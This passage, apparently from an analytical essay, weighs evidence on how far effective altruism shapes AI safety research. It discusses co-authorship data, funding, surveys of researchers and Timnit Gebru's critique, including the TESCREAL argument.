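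The gap is real, but the last row of the table makes it look less severe. Just over half of the authors who had published more than once had used terms from both fields. A single ethics term is enough to make a safety author "mixed", so this doesn't prove that half of them do serious work on both, but many researchers clearly know the other field's vocabulary. Removing the best-connected authors, almost a tenth of the total, raised the figure by less than eight percentage points, so the claim that the connection is fragile also needs some caution.

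Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety, but they did not examine authors' ties to the movement. They counted 9,634 authors whose papers used only safety terms, while BlueDot estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety. Some of the authors were students, and many wrote a single paper, but the comparison suggests that most people who publish on safety topics are outside the community that BlueDot and MATS have in mind, where EA ties are common.

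The study left out preprints and forum posts, where people close to EA publish much of their work, so it makes safety research look more conventional than it is. But the several thousand safety papers it counted all went through a conference's peer review, which partly answers the charge that researchers in the field only talk to each other.

### The case from AI ethics

The best-known critic of the ties between effective altruism and AI safety is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 when she refused to take her name off a paper about the harms of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

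Gebru made her case in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Wired, 2022), published the month FTX failed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. She describes effective altruists as an "overwhelmingly white male group" with alarming influence, and argues that their ideology now drives AI research. In her view, they have started a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She contrasts the fear of an AI apocalypse "imagined by the privileged few" with the work of Te Hiku Media, which she offers as a better model. Te Hiku Media builds language technology for te reo Māori and licenses its data so that Māori benefit first.

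Two years later she and Émile P. Torres, who had found Bostrom's 1996 email, published a paper on where the wish to build AGI came from. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that much of it has roots in Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they had coined the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements. Torres cited Bostrom, who helped found longtermism and whose institute shared offices with CEA.

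The paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as the one by Ahmed and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the argument in that issue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say. The two papers therefore come from people who share an outlook of their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams.

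Gebru is largely right about money in the early years. Effective altruist donors supported OpenAI when it was small and supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 funding. Campos and Schiff add that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. But DeepMind began in 2010, before the vote that chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", so the movement can't have started the race. Technology companies have since put in far more money than any effective altruist.

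Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, which fits poorly with the claim that effective altruists wanted a race. But most also rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. Gebru can fairly point out that people who want to slow AI development may still speed it up.

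She is also right that safety programmes send people to the companies building advanced AI, as MATS's alumni surveys show, but it is unknown how many would have gone there anyway. Her description of the people involved fits some groups better than others. Men made up 84% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, but only about two-thirds of the effective altruists.

If effective altruism drove the research agenda of AI as a whole, we would expect safety papers to be common at the field's main conferences. Papers that used only safety terms made up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's original collection. Counting papers can't measure their authors' power, though, and a few papers could matter a great deal if the people who wrote them advise governments or run companies.

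For people in AI ethics, the most important charge is that fear of future disasters diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms. Research on superintelligence doesn't help a man jailed because of a faulty face recognition system. Safety researchers can answer that a catastrophe would also harm the poorest people, but that doesn't address the complaint about who has to wait for help.

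The available figures don't show that ethics lost out to safety. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, although two of their twelve conferences specialise in ethics. Campos and Schiff note that government documents about AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. It also isn't clear that the money EA donors gave to AI safety would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, since a donor who follows EA's methods might have chosen malaria or pandemics instead. Nobody has compared how much the two fields receive from philanthropists or companies, which would be a better test than counting papers.

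The argument from eugenics is the weakest of the four. Many of the links are real, since some of the same people were transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists. But the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, and a person can worry about AI without inheriting anything from the eugenicists. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan calls the beliefs only loosely connected and questions whether the label explains anything. Globaia, summarising Gebru and Torres's paper, says that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI don't know they are close to them.

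The EA Survey gives another reason to doubt that people who accept one of these ideas accept the rest. Respondents disagreed about longtermism and were mildly sceptical that most of the future's value will come from digital minds. Someone who campaigns for better conditions on chicken farms may have little in common with a transhumanist who hopes to upload his brain. A history of ideas can still reveal blind spots, such as whose future people imagine when they talk about humanity's potential, but it is much less useful for judging a particular safety test.

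### What has changed since the studies

Companies and governments now employ their own safety staff, which affects the older findings most. Campos and Schiff already saw power moving from non-profits and universities to industry. An engineer who tests models at Google no longer needs an EA donor to pay for the work. Gebru's account of who funds AI development is out of date for the same reason, though her questions about who benefits still apply.

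AE Studio's survey has probably become outdated faster than the EA Survey. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed did not expect AGI within five years, but that view may have changed, and many people have joined the field since. The EA Survey also predates 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI, which may have changed who joins the movement.

Roytburg and Miller's finding is more likely to still hold, because the papers they studied run into 2025 and researchers rarely change all their collaborators at once. But they looked only at conference papers, so they would miss a safety engineer and an ethics specialist who work together at a company without publishing.

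Ahmed and colleagues expected members of the community to take its ideas with them into industry, universities and policy. A government institute that hires people who trained at FHI or through MATS may judge evidence much as they learned to, even if none of them still calls themselves an effective altruist. Those habits should weaken if it instead hires people who spent their careers in cyber security or aviation.

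Researchers could find out which is happening by surveying a random sample drawn from the staff lists of AI companies, government institutes and non-profits. They would have to ask separately whether people identify with EA, how they first became interested in AI safety, and whether EA donors have ever paid for their training or work. Surveys that recruit on LessWrong would probably miss, for example, a civil servant who doesn't identify with EA but whose training was paid for by an EA donor.
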